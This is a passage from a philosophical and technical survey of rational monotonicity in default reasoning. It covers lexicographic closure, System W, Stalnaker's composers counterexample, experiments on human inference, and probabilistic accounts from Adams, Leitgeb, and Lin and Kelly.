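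Adding a conclusion of rational closure to the knowledge base never changes the closure. The lexicographic closure lacks this stability. Lehmann shows this with two examples, which we can again describe in terms of Jon.

Suppose a knowledge base contains only the default that Jon is normally tall and fair. If we learn that he is not both, that default fails and we conclude nothing more. Now suppose we add the default that Jon is normally tall, which already followed from the first default. The new default can still hold, so we conclude that Jon is tall.

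In the other, we start with separate defaults that Jon is normally tall and that Jon is normally fair. If we learn that Jon is short, we still conclude that he is fair. Now we add the default that Jon is normally either both tall and fair or neither, which also followed already. If Jon is short and fair, he violates the height default and the new one. If he is short and dark, he violates the height and hair defaults. Both possibilities now violate two defaults, so we can no longer conclude that Jon is fair.

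Bourne and Parsons explain the effect in terms of strength. They prove that adding a default already in the lexicographic closure makes it hold more strongly, because violating it then counts as an additional violation. If the default was not in the rational closure, adding it may also raise the ranks of other defaults.

This instability answers Lehmann and Magidor's argument about short Swedes. Suppose we find that only half of short Swedes are fair. We can add the default that Swedes are normally either both tall and fair or neither. This is true, since most Swedes are both, and it removes the unwanted presumption that short Swedes are fair. It also removes the presumption that dark-haired Swedes are tall, and someone reading the knowledge base would have trouble guessing why such a redundant default was there. Still, the lexicographic closure allows the correction that Lehmann and Magidor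 thought impossible.

Lehmann defends this sensitivity by arguing that any presumptive reading leads to it. His argument is strong when we compare two separate defaults with one combined default. Evidence that Jon is short defeats the combined default entirely but leaves the separate default about hair untouched, so nobody can treat the two knowledge bases alike without giving up the presumption in one of them.

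It is less clear whether adding a default we already accept must change our conclusions. Under maximum entropy, we can add "Jon is normally tall" to the combined default with exactly the strength it already had. Its cost is then 0, so it changes nothing. This does not always work, because in the example with separate defaults, the equations for the costs have several solutions once we add the third default. The new default has cost 0 in one solution, but in others one of the original defaults does. Bourne and Parsons accept that we can preserve our conclusions in such cases only by choosing the right solution.

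### The price in computation

The lexicographic closure is also harder to compute. Rational closure only requires checking whether a case is consistent with whole ranks of defaults. For the lexicographic closure, we must find how many defaults of each rank can hold together, and twenty defaults of the same rank have more than a million subsets.

Lehmann reports that the problem is NP-hard, co-NP-hard and in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions. It would not have to list the subsets, because it could ask whether a case is consistent with at least ten defaults of a given rank, then at least fifteen, and so on. Lehmann left open how hard the lexicographic closure is to compute for Horn formulas, where rational closure takes polynomial time. Lehmann suggested using rational closure as a "quick and dirty approximation",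 since its conclusions about any case that has a rank are safe.

### Other extensions of rational closure

Rational closure can be extended in other ways besides the lexicographic closure. In *Defeasible Entailment*, Casini, Meyer and Varzinczak studied the class of all rational relations that extend it without ruling out any further situations. Each comes from a ranked model that keeps every comparison made by rational closure and may break some of its ties. Rational closure is the most cautious member of the class. The lexicographic closure is not the boldest, although others had conjectured that it was. In the wings example, it leaves open whether a flightless bird with wings is a penguin, because the two situations tie at (0, 1). A bolder relation can break the tie and yield the conclusion that the bird is not a penguin. Some relations in the class break every tie, so extending rational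 closure does not require any reason for preferring one situation to another.

Komo and Beierle's System W, like the lexicographic closure, compares violated defaults rank by rank, starting with the most specific. But it compares them by inclusion instead of by number, so it breaks fewer ties. A penguin with wings violates only "birds fly", while an otherwise similar penguin without wings violates that default and one more. So we can still conclude that penguins have wings, as *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) proves. But System W loses rational monotonicity, which fails for the flightless bird, the silent bird and the silent ground-nester.

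In *Reasoning in Defeasible Description Logics with System W and Lexicographic Inference*, Casini, Haldimann and Meyer (2025) note that System W extends rational closure and that the lexicographic closure extends System W. They illustrate the difference between System W and the lexicographic closure with a stuffed penguin. Birds normally have feathers and penguins normally have waterproof feathers, but stuffed animals normally have no feathers. Whether or not the stuffed penguin has feathers, it violates one of the two more specific defaults. In the lexicographic closure, this is a tie, which the general default about birds breaks, so we conclude that the stuffed penguin has feathers. In System W, neither set of violated defaults includes the other, so we conclude nothing about whether it has feathers.

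Casini, Haldimann and Meyer find the lexicographic answer "a bit arbitrary" and consider System W better justified. They seem right about this example. Once we have taken into account that penguins have feathers, the fact that birds in general do is hardly further evidence about a stuffed penguin.

Some of this work has also made the presumption of independence more precise. When a knowledge base divides into parts that share no basic propositions, a condition called syntax splitting requires that what we learn about one part not affect our conclusions about another. For example, if the parts are "Jon is normally tall" and "Jon is normally fair", learning that Jon is short should not affect what we conclude about his hair. Rational closure violates this condition, but *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (2022) proves that System W satisfies it. A more general version allows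 the parts to share some propositions, as the defaults about flight and wings share "bird".

Wilhelm, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2026), in *c-Core closure and syntax splitting for conditional belief bases*, describe a method that satisfies both versions and also obeys rational monotonicity. It works through the defaults in layers and assigns each a penalty, keeping the penalties as low as the method permits. This generalises the maximum-entropy ranking to every consistent knowledge base. In their version of the penguin example, which has beaks instead of wings, the defaults about birds have a penalty of 1 and those about penguins a penalty of 2, so a penguin with a beak is more typical than one without. But these penalties are the same as before, so they produce the same tie. If we learn that a penguin either flies or lacks a beak, c-core closure does not let us conclude that it is a bird,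 although rational closure does.

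## Do the counterexamples refute rational monotonicity?

Robert Stalnaker proposed a case in which a sensible reasoner seems to violate rational monotonicity. Strasser and Antonelli (2024) describe it in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, using three composers. We start by believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French, though we could be wrong about any of them.

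1. We learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Verdi might be French or Bizet might be Italian, so we give up both beliefs. Nothing we have learned conflicts with Satie's being French, so we still conclude that he is.
2. At the start, we would have denied that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. Now that we have no view about Verdi's nationality, we no longer deny it.
3. We then learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots too. All three composers must have the same nationality, but it could be French or Italian, so we no longer conclude that Satie is French.

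Let a be "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots", b "Satie is French", and c "Verdi and Satie are compatriots". Both premises of rational monotonicity hold, since a |~ b holds and a |~ not-c does not. The rule then requires (a and c) |~ b, which fails.

If French and Italian are the only nationalities in play, four situations remain once we know that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots.

| Situation | Initial beliefs that turn out false |
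|---|---|
| Only Satie is French | Bizet's nationality |
| All three are French | Verdi's nationality |
| All three are Italian | Bizet's and Satie's nationalities |
| Only Satie is Italian | Verdi's and Satie's nationalities |

Learning that Verdi and Satie are compatriots leaves only the two situations in which all three share a nationality. The dispute is whether one is more typical than the other.

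### Lehmann's musicians

Lehmann replied to an example of this form, about musicians, which he took from Ginsberg's work on counterfactuals. In his symbolic version, we accept p, q and r by default, then learn that exactly one of p and r is true. We still conclude q, but we have no view about whether exactly one of q and r is true. The question is whether we should still conclude q after learning that exactly one of q and r is true.

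This is Stalnaker's case if p means "Bizet is French", q means "Satie is French", and r means "Verdi is Italian". If French and Italian are the only nationalities, exactly one of p and r is true when Bizet and Verdi are compatriots, and exactly one of q and r is true when Satie and Verdi are.

The translation is no longer exact if we allow other nationalities, because Verdi and Bizet could both be German, which would make p and r both false. But this doesn't affect the verdicts, because the new situations are less typical than some we already had. Making Verdi and Bizet German violates the defaults about both of them, whereas making them French violates only the one about Verdi.

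Lehmann agrees that we should at first conclude that Satie is French and have no view about whether Verdi and Satie are compatriots. He calls this "the common wisdom". He rejects only the last step. One default fails if all three composers are French, and two fail if all three are Italian. He considers the first situation more typical, so he thinks we should continue to believe that Satie is French.

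Counting can also protect the rule from a counterexample by making the rule inapplicable. In another version of the example, we learn that either Verdi is French or Bizet and Satie are both Italian, and we conclude that Bizet and Satie are compatriots. If we then learn that Bizet is Italian, we give up this conclusion. This violates rational monotonicity in Poole's system for the same reason as the example of the flightless and silent birds.

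If we count violations, we expect from the start that only the default about Verdi fails, so we expect Bizet to be French. Rational monotonicity then allows us to give up the conclusion, because we have learned something we expected to be false.

### Does the count measure typicality?

Lehmann chose to count violations because doing so secures rational monotonicity, so he can't use counting to defend the rule without an independent reason to think that more violations make a situation less typical.

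Suppose that each of the three defaults is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Once we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, Verdi is equally likely to be French or Italian, so learning that Satie has the same nationality as Verdi gives us no evidence about whether Satie is French. The probability that he is French stays at 90%. Someone who thinks of the composers in this way has no reason to suspend judgement about Satie, so Lehmann is right about the last step.

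But suppose we are much surer about Verdi, and the default about him is right 99 times out of 100. When we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, they are probably both Italian, and the chance that Verdi and Satie are compatriots is only one in six. If we then learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, the probability that Satie is French falls from 90% to 45%. We should give up the conclusion that Satie is French, though we would keep it by Lehmann's count. Giving it up doesn't violate rational monotonicity, because we expected Verdi and Satie not to be compatriots.

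Counting failed defaults gives the right answer when the defaults are independent and about equally reliable, but we can't tell from a list of defaults whether they are. The count also changes if we write the same beliefs differently. Suppose we include both "Verdi is Italian" and "Verdi is not French". If all three composers are French, two defaults now fail, as many as when all three are Italian.

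Lehmann notes that if we could repeat a default in the knowledge base to mark it as stronger, the result would depend on the number of copies. We could then express that we are surer about Verdi, but we would have to know how much surer.

The following table compares Stalnaker's verdicts with those of the constructions that sort situations into levels.

| | Satie is French, if Verdi and Bizet are compatriots | In that case, Verdi and Satie are not compatriots | Satie is French, if all three are compatriots |
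|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | Concluded | Not concluded | Not concluded |
| Rational closure | Not concluded | Not concluded | Not concluded |
| Lexicographic closure | Concluded | Not concluded | Concluded |
| Lexicographic closure, with Verdi's default written twice | Concluded | Concluded | Not concluded |

Rational closure avoids the counterexample, but it requires us to give up too much. All four situations violate at least one default, so rational closure puts them on the same level, and we give up our belief about Satie when we get the news about Verdi and Bizet.

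Every construction in the table disagrees with Stalnaker somewhere, and so must any other way of sorting situations into levels. If we conclude from the first piece of news that Satie is French, the situation in which all three are Italian can't be on the lowest remaining level. If we don't conclude that Verdi and Satie are not compatriots, some situation in which they are compatriots must be on that level. That leaves only the situation in which all three are French. It is therefore more typical than the one in which all three are Italian, so after the second piece of news we have to conclude that Satie is French.

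This limits a reply in *Beyond counter-examples to nonmonotonic formalisms*, which attributes the counterexamples to rational closure to a wrong choice of ordering, not to the use of a single ordering. This explains rational closure's behavior here well. With a better ordering, we would still believe that Satie is French after hearing about Verdi and Bizet. But the reply doesn't help against Stalnaker's counterexample, since no ordering into levels fits all three of his verdicts.

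### What every counterexample needs

Makinson found the smallest model that violates rational monotonicity, and Lehmann and Magidor published it. Like the green birds example, it has three situations, x, y and z, where x is more typical than y, but z cannot be compared with either.

If we know only that one of the three is true, we conclude that it is not y, but we don't expect it to be x. If we then learn that it is not x, we have to give up the conclusion that it is not y.

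In the composers example, x is the situation in which only Satie is French, y the one in which all three are Italian, and z the one in which all three are French. y is less typical than x because Satie is Italian in y. The missing comparisons are between z and x and between z and y.

In every violation of rational monotonicity in a preferential model, a |~ b holds, but neither a |~ not-c nor (a and c) |~ b does.

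1. Since a |~ not-c fails, c is true in one of the most typical a-situations. Call it z.
2. Since (a and c) |~ b fails, b is false in one of the most typical situations where a and c are both true. Call it y.
3. Since a |~ b holds, y is not one of the most typical a-situations. So one of them, x, is more typical than y. This means that c is false in x, or y would not be among the most typical situations where a and c are true.
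4. No a-situation is more typical than x or z, so these two are not comparable, and y is not more typical than z. Nor is z more typical than y, since a and c are both true in z.

Anyone defending a counterexample must therefore defend the missing comparisons. Makinson's model also shows that disjunctive rationality does not imply rational monotonicity. The model has only three situations, and violating disjunctive rationality takes at least four.

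### A tie, or no view?

When we don't conclude not-c from a, it may be because we think some a-situations where c is true are as typical as any, or because we have no view about how typical c is.

Ranked models allow only the first reading, because for any two situations in them, either one is more typical or they are equally typical. In a preferential model without levels, we know only that no a-situation is more typical than the one we are considering, perhaps because we have not compared it with some of them. Rational monotonicity is hard to deny if we think c is typical enough, but if we have no view, the rule makes our lack of an opinion a reason to keep a conclusion.

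We can use Stalnaker's case to tell the two apart. Suppose the situation in which only Satie is French is exactly as typical as the one in which all three are French. If we make the first a little less typical, by making Satie Italian too, the second should now be more typical. We would then conclude that Satie is French when we learn that all three are compatriots. Someone who still suspends judgement did not consider the two original situations equally typical.

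Refusing both the tie and a ranking seems reasonable if we don't know how secure our belief about Verdi is compared with the other two. If all three beliefs are equally secure, we should go on believing that Satie is French when we learn that he and Verdi are compatriots. If our belief about Verdi is much more secure, we should have expected them not to be compatriots, and we should give up that belief about Satie on learning that they are. If we can't tell which is true, we have no good reason to adopt either policy, and Stalnaker's verdicts accurately reflect what we don't know.

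A defender of the rule can answer that we should decide how all situations compare, since leaving some uncompared prevents us from drawing conclusions that we might need. That may be a good reason to adopt a convention for comparing them, but it does not show that a person who leaves some uncompared has made a mistake.

How much this matters depends on what conditional assertions are meant to describe. Stalnaker (1994) distinguished two conceptions of default reasoning. On one, a sentence has implicit as well as explicit content, and its default conclusions follow deductively from the implicit content. On the other, default reasoning is belief revision, and a |~ b means that we should accept b after revising our beliefs to include a.

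According to Strasser and Antonelli, Stalnaker's counterexample uses a belief-revision reading that Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors had proposed in 1991. On this reading, inference concerns what we should conclude from our initial beliefs when we learn something new. Gaps in what we think are therefore part of our state of mind, and a theory of rational belief has to allow for them or explain why they are irrational. On the implicit-content conception, we can treat levels as part of a convention about what a knowledge base leaves unsaid. Lehmann thinks his constructions fit well into an implicit-content framework, so he can use this defence. However, it gives up part of the original case for the rule, because Kraus and colleagues had said that any rational reasoner should accept rational monotonicity, which is a claim about reasoners and not about a convention.

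I think the composers example does refute that stronger claim.

 It leaves the weaker one standing, that a reasoner who has settled every comparison must obey the rule.

### Defaults with an "unless"

Another kind of counterexample comes from default logic. Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo found that ordinary defaults sometimes interacted in Reiter's system to produce unwanted conclusions, so they introduced semi-normal defaults, which carry an extra condition. Lehmann's example has the form "presume p unless q is false". For example, a court might presume that a witness is reliable unless the witness is related to the accused.

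- If we know nothing about the witness, we presume that the witness is reliable.
- If we know that the witness is a relative, the policy does not apply, and we presume nothing about reliability.
- If we know nothing about the witness, we do not presume that the witness is unrelated to the accused, because the policy gives us no reason to.

Lehmann reports general agreement on all three points, which together violate rational monotonicity. We conclude that the witness is reliable and have no expectation about family ties, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that the witness is a relative. Makinson's pattern appears here too, since a reliable stranger is more typical than an unreliable relative, and a reliable relative is comparable with neither.

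Lehmann keeps rational monotonicity and rejects semi-normal defaults. He holds that even the simplest of these defaults "cannot be given a rational interpretation", and that we don't need them because the lexicographic closure handles the troublesome interactions using ordinary defaults. He accepts that this view conflicts with logic programming, where, under a basic rule, we conclude A if we have concluded B and cannot conclude C. Such rules work much like semi-normal defaults and violate rational monotonicity for the same reason.

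This shows that we can resolve conflicts without semi-normal defaults, but not that a rational person can't hold one. The response also fits badly with Kraus and colleagues' argument that if we expect a great party, but wouldn't expect one if Peter came, we should expect Peter to stay away. Lehmann asks why we should presume q when we have no specific information, and evidently thinks we shouldn't. But the two cases have the same form if q is "Peter stays away".

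The difference must therefore lie in why we hold the default. We expect a great party because we have some picture of how the evening will go, and if Peter would spoil it, that picture presumably doesn't include him. The court's presumption is a policy about how to treat witnesses, and a court can follow it without picturing a typical witness. Rational monotonicity looks sound for defaults that describe what we expect, but much less so for defaults that express a policy. McCarthy's examples of default reasoning included policies and conventions, so a defender who excludes them defends the rule for only part of default reasoning.

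### Counterfactuals and belief revision

Pollock and others rejected CV, the axiom of conditional logic that matches rational monotonicity, mainly for subjunctive conditionals. CV applies when b would be true if a were true, and it is not the case that c would be false if a were true. It then follows that b would be true if a and c were both true. According to Lehmann, people generally used the musicians example to make the same point about counterfactuals.

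Lehmann and Magidor answered that defaults, unlike counterfactuals, do not depend on how things actually are. This difference is real, since when we ask what would have been true if Verdi and Bizet had been compatriots, we know their actual nationalities and consider how history might have gone otherwise. But Stalnaker's version contains no counterfactuals. It concerns someone who learns that Verdi and Bizet *are* compatriots, and the verdicts seem just as plausible as before. The difference between defaults and counterfactuals therefore doesn't answer the example. Lehmann's later reply, that one situation violates fewer defaults, at least addresses it directly.

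Rott (2004), in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, argues more broadly against principles that hold in classical logic and that theorists of rational belief had kept even after giving up monotonicity. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, describe his case as a counterexample to several postulates of AGM, the standard theory of belief revision.

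Rational monotonicity has a close counterpart in AGM. Suppose that after learning a, we believe b and do not believe not-c. The AGM postulates imply that we keep all our beliefs when we learn something consistent with them, so we still believe b if we then learn c. They also imply that, in this case, whatever we believe after learning a and then c, we also believe after learning both at once. So we still believe b after learning a and c together.

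Rott traces the failure of the principles to a problem in the theory of rational choice that carries over to belief. To see how such a problem might arise, suppose that Ann orders steak only in restaurants with good cooks, and salmon elsewhere. If we hear that she ordered salmon or steak, we guess salmon. If we hear that she ordered salmon, steak or snails, we take the snails as a sign of a good cook and guess steak. Now we learn that she did not order the snails. This leaves salmon or steak, and we guessed salmon when those were the options, so it seems that we should switch from steak to salmon.

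We should not do this, because we still know that snails were on the menu. The statement "Ann ordered salmon or steak" omits what we learned from the way the options were presented. In *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009), Stalnaker similarly stressed the importance of meta-information, or information about one's sources of information. According to Pacuit and colleagues, Rott agreed that meta-information matters in his own example, but he used it to explain why the example conflicts with the principles. Stalnaker thought it showed that the conditions for applying the principles were not met, so there was no conflict.

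Stalnaker's argument is stronger, at least for conditional assertions, which require all of our evidence on the left of the |~ sign. The restaurant example also gives us no reason to reject rational monotonicity in particular. When we guessed steak, we already expected that Ann had not ordered the snails. If learning this could make us switch our guess to salmon, the example would also refute cautious monotonicity, which most critics of rational monotonicity want to keep.

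Can we dismiss the composers example in the same way? Pacuit and colleagues warn that an apparent counterexample may only show that someone applied a theory without enough detail. In one of their examples, two experts each report that a different coin is lying tails up, and a more reliable expert then says the first coin is heads up. Whether we should change our minds about the second coin depends on whether we think the coins, or the reports, are connected, which the example doesn't specify.

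The composers story also lacks detail, since it leaves out how firmly we hold each belief. Any detail that settles this will give us an ordering into levels, and the counterexample will disappear. Adding such detail corrects the story if it merely omitted how firmly the person holds each belief, but if the person really has no view on the matter, a description that supplies one is wrong.

### What people conclude

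Much of this debate relies on intuitions about examples, so one question is whether people generally reason in accordance with the rule. Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, tested 88 first-year psychology students in Toulouse with no training in logic. The students answered 46 questions about strangers supposedly picked from a phone book. For each pair of descriptions, such as a lawyer with a large income and a lawyer without one, they marked on a line how possible each was. The researchers counted a student as accepting "lawyers normally have large incomes" if the student rated the first as more possible than the second.

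The researchers tested rational monotonicity with one set of questions. The premises were that lawyers normally have large incomes, and that it is not the case that lawyers normally don't speak Italian. The conclusion was that lawyers who speak Italian normally have large incomes. Students answered by marking a point or a range on a line, so the researchers analysed the lowest, middle and highest values separately. Using the lowest values, 49 students accepted both the premises and the conclusion, and 19 accepted neither. At most 12 accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. Accepting the premises correlated significantly with accepting the conclusion in all three analyses, at 0.49 for the lowest values and 0.36 for both the middle and highest values.

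These results are some evidence that people obey the rule in easy cases, but a student who reasoned monotonically would have given the same answers, since few people would think that speaking Italian makes a lawyer poorer. The team's 2002 article, *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference*, addressed this by looking at cases where the participants' inferences were not monotonic. The evidence from those cases supported And, Cut and cautious monotonicity, but the article described rational monotonicity as only "plausibly supported".

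The method also makes it hard to detect the kind of reasoner Stalnaker has in mind, who finds some possibilities incomparable. The students marked their answers on a line, where any two points are either in order or in the same place. They could be inconsistent from one question to the next, and they could mark a range to express uncertainty, but the analysis reduced each range to a single number, so no two possibilities could come out as incomparable.

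*An Experimental Analysis of Possibilistic Default Reasoning* (Benferhat and Bonnefon, 2004) found that people's reasoning had properties similar to those of Lehmann's lexicographic closure, and unlike those of two other methods. One of these was minimum specificity, the counterpart of rational closure in possibility theory. This favours the lexicographic closure as a description of how people reason, but it isn't evidence for rational monotonicity, because rational closure obeys that rule too. *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies* reports a further experiment with thirteen patterns of inference, whose results also supported the psychological relevance of rationality properties.

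Kuhnmünch and Ragni (2014), in *Can Formal Non-monotonic Systems Properly Describe Human Reasoning?*, got much less favourable results with a different method. They gave students in Freiburg premises about the shapes, colours and fillings of figures made in a factory, such as "The circular figures are normally green". The students had no relevant background knowledge and had to construct a conclusion themselves or answer that nothing followed with certainty. In a preliminary test, 16.67% of answers to one version of the rational monotonicity task agreed with the rule, and no answers to another version did. Kuhnmünch and Ragni thought these tasks were so difficult that they might affect answers to the other tasks, so they put them at the end of the main questionnaire.

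In the main experiment, which had 26 participants, the answers for rational monotonicity did not differ significantly from an even split between following the rule and not following it. Significantly more answers went against cautious monotonicity than for it. If these results were a reason to reject rational monotonicity, they would also be a reason to reject cautious monotonicity, which is one of the six preferential rules. Asking for conclusions that follow "with certainty" may also have discouraged students from drawing default conclusions.

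The wording was a further problem. When Kuhnmünch and Ragni asked the same 26 students whether "The circular figures are not normally green" is equivalent to "The circular figures normally are not green", 20 said yes. But rational monotonicity depends on the difference between the two, because one of its premises is that a-cases are *not normally* cases where c is false. Someone who reads "not normally" as "normally not" will take this to mean that a-cases are normally cases where c is true. The rule then becomes cautious monotonicity, which requires expecting c rather than merely having no view about it.

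## Does rational monotonicity fit reasoning from high probability?

Suppose 100 trains use a line each month, and 92 of them arrive on time. Fifteen run in snow, and only 7 of those arrive on time. If we accept a default whenever its conclusion is true in at least 90% of cases, we accept that trains normally arrive on time. We do not accept that trains normally run without snow, because only 85% do. Rational monotonicity then requires us to accept that trains in snow normally arrive on time, although the probability that a train in snow does so is only 7/15, less than half.

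Raising the threshold does not help. If we add 900 trains that all run on time and without snow, the same example works with a threshold of 99%.

However, a fixed threshold also breaks some of the six basic rules, so the example is not a problem for rational monotonicity alone. If 92 of the original 100 trains have working heating and none of the 8 cold trains is late, then only 84 trains are both warm and on time, and the rule And fails. Lehmann and Magidor rejected fixed thresholds for this reason.

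We could try to preserve the And rule by accepting everything that follows from highly probable propositions taken together. In a fair lottery with three tickets and a threshold of 2/3, we would then accept that each ticket loses, and also that one wins. A higher threshold avoids this contradiction, but *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (Lin and Kelly 2012) describes another problem. Suppose ticket 1 wins with probability 1/2, tickets 2 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, and the threshold is 3/4. We accept that tickets 2 and 3 lose, so we accept that ticket 1 wins. Then we learn that ticket 3 has lost. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, but ticket 2's chance of losing falls to 2/3, below the threshold, so we no longer accept that ticket 1 wins. This violates cautious monotonicity, because we have given up a conclusion after learning something we already accepted.

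### Infinitely small exceptions

All the rules hold if "by default" means that the probability of an exception is infinitely small. Lehmann and Magidor worked this out using Abraham Robinson's non-standard analysis, which keeps the usual arithmetic of the real numbers but adds infinitesimals, numbers closer to zero than any positive real number. In their models, a |~ b holds when the probability of not-b given a is infinitesimal or zero, or when a has probability 0.

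And holds because the sum of two infinitesimals is infinitesimal. The proof of rational monotonicity takes two lines:

1. P(not-b | a and c) ≤ P(not-b | a) / P(c | a), because every case where a and c are true and b is false is also an a-case where b is false.
2. If a |~ b holds and a |~ not-c does not, the numerator is infinitesimal and the denominator is not, so the quotient is infinitesimal and (a and c) |~ b holds.

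The first line is also true of ordinary probabilities, and it explains why the rule failed in the train example. There, 8% of trains are late and 15% run in snow, so at most 8/15 of the trains in snow can be late, and exactly that fraction are. The rule is safe when c is much more common than exceptions to the default. For example, if 99% of a-cases are b-cases and at least 20% are c-cases, then b is true in at least 95% of the cases where both a and c are true. The rule can fail with a fixed threshold because c may be barely more common than the exceptions, but it holds with infinitesimals because c is then infinitely more common.

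Lehmann and Magidor also proved the converse for languages with countably many formulas: every rational relation comes from some probability model of this kind. They start from a ranked model of the relation. If the model is finite, we can give each level an infinitesimal fraction ε of the probability of the level below, and divide each level's share equally among its situations. For example, a model might have the ordinary flier on level 0, the injured bird and the ordinary penguin on level 1, and the flying penguin on level 2. The levels then get probabilities in the ratio 1 : ε : ε². The probability that a bird does not fly is about ε, and the probability that a penguin flies is about 2ε, so by default birds fly and penguins do not. A bird that does not fly is equally likely to be injured or a penguin, so we conclude neither. Infinite models need a longer argument, because a level can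 contain infinitely many situations and the levels can descend without end.

This result has a weakness as an argument for the rule, because the models already contain the levels that critics dispute. In these models, either two positive probabilities have the same order of magnitude or one is infinitely smaller than the other, and orders of magnitude behave exactly like levels of typicality. The models also require exceptions to have infinitesimal probability, and few defaults meet that standard when we use ordinary frequencies. If one bird in a million cannot fly, the probability of an exception is small but not infinitesimal.

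Some ordinary probabilities behave like infinitesimal ones. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) discusses big-stepped probabilities, in which each situation is more probable than all the less probable ones together, as with 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. With these probabilities, b is more likely than not, given a, exactly when b is true in the most probable a-situation. Each situation has its own level, so accepting whatever is more likely than not satisfies rational monotonicity. The train probabilities are also big-stepped, since 85 trains are on time without snow, 8 are late in snow and 7 are on time in snow. If we accepted whatever is more likely than not, we would expect no snow, so rational monotonicity would not require us to conclude that trains in snow are on time. The rule failed with a threshold of 90% because we then accepted that trains are on time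 but not that they run without snow.

### What holds for all high probabilities

The philosopher Ernest Adams had used ordinary probabilities in a different way in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975). On his definition, a knowledge base entails a |~ b if we can make the probability of b given a as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of its defaults close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that whenever each default has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − ε. We consider only probability assignments that give every antecedent a positive probability.

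For a finite, consistent knowledge base, this yields exactly what follows by the six rules. It does not imply that green birds fly. However small δ is, the flightless birds could make up a proportion δ of all birds and be the only green ones. Then the probability that a bird flies is 1 − δ, but the probability that a green bird flies is 0.

Adams also found a version with a definite bound, which Thorn and Schurz (2016) use in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*. If a conclusion follows by the six rules, its probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. So if two defaults each have 5% exceptions, any conclusion that follows from them by these rules has at most 10% exceptions. This bound does not apply to the inference about green birds.

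Adams's result is compatible with Lehmann and Magidor's because Adams considers what is probable under every probability assignment that makes the knowledge base probable, while Lehmann and Magidor consider what is nearly certain under a single assignment. As we saw, ranked models show the same difference, since each one obeys rational monotonicity but the conclusions they all share are only those that the six rules yield.

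### Beliefs that survive new evidence

Philosophers who study how belief should relate to ordinary probability have continued the dispute. Goodman and Salow (2023) note in *Belief Revision from Probability* that when a |~ b is read in terms of belief revision, rational monotonicity becomes a principle called Preservation. Under this principle, if we don't believe that p is false, learning p should not make us give up any beliefs.

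Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory satisfies rational monotonicity. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) states his rule that our strongest belief, the conjunction of everything we believe, should be the strongest stable proposition. A proposition is stable for a threshold t, which must be at least 1/2, if its probability stays above t whatever we learn that is logically consistent with it. When there are finitely many situations, a strongest stable proposition always exists.

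In the train example with a threshold of 80%, "the train is on time" has a probability of 92%, but this falls to 7/15 if we learn that it is snowing, so the proposition is not stable. "The train is on time and it is not snowing" has a probability of 85%. It describes a single situation, so learning anything compatible with it cannot lower its probability. It is therefore stable, and it is our strongest belief. Since we now expect no snow, we can give up the belief that the train is on time when we learn that it is snowing, without violating Preservation. With a threshold of 90%, only propositions that cover all 100 trains are stable, so we don't believe that the train is on time to begin with.

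With the lower threshold, we believe "the train is on time" as part of a stable whole, although it is not stable by itself. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes being stable from being part of a stable whole, since the two are easy to confuse.

To see why Preservation holds, let K be our strongest belief, and suppose we learn c, which is compatible with K. K's probability stays above the threshold, and would stay above it if we then learned anything else compatible with "K and c". So "K and c" is stable under the new probabilities. Our new strongest belief is at least as strong as "K and c", so we keep all our earlier beliefs.

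However, we may form new beliefs after learning something we already believed. Suppose that Ann holds 745 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle, Bob holds 240 and Cathy 15, and the threshold is 75%. Our strongest belief is that Ann or Bob will win. We then learn that Cathy did not win, which we already believed. Ann's chance rises from 74.5% to 75.6%, so we conclude that Ann won. This violates Cut, which follows from the six rules. Leitgeb can avoid the violation by letting the threshold rise when we get new evidence, but Goodman and Salow object that stability gives us no reason to raise it.

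### Why Lin and Kelly give up the rule

Lin and Kelly start from a requirement about how belief and probability should fit together. When we get new evidence, we can revise our beliefs directly, or we can update our probabilities and then work out what to believe from the new ones. An acceptance rule *tracks conditioning* if both methods always give the same beliefs.

Another raffle shows why this conflicts with rational monotonicity. Ann holds 31 of 70 tickets, Bob 29 and Cathy 10. When only two people can have won, we accept that the favourite won if the odds are better than 3 to 1. We also accept Inclusion, the principle that our new beliefs must follow from our old ones together with what we learned. Inclusion follows from the six rules.

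1. If we learned that Bob did not win, the odds between Ann and Cathy would be 31 to 10, so we would conclude that Ann won. By Inclusion, our original beliefs must already have ruled out Cathy.
2. If we learned that Ann did not win, the odds between Bob and Cathy would be 29 to 10, which is not enough to rule out Cathy. If we had originally left Bob open, Preservation would have made us go on ruling out Cathy. So we must have ruled out Bob too.
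3. We therefore believed from the start that Ann would win. If we learned that Ann or Bob won, Preservation would make us keep this belief, although the odds between them are only 31 to 29.

Lin and Kelly prove that, for any question with at least three possible answers, no sensible acceptance rule can track conditioning and satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation. A sensible rule is consistent, keeps accepting an answer as the probabilities move in a straight line towards certainty in it, and accepts single answers over some range of probabilities but only a disjunction of answers over some other range. Anyone who wants a sensible acceptance rule and keeps the six basic rules must therefore give up either tracking or rational monotonicity. Leitgeb gives up part of tracking, while Lin and Kelly give up rational monotonicity.

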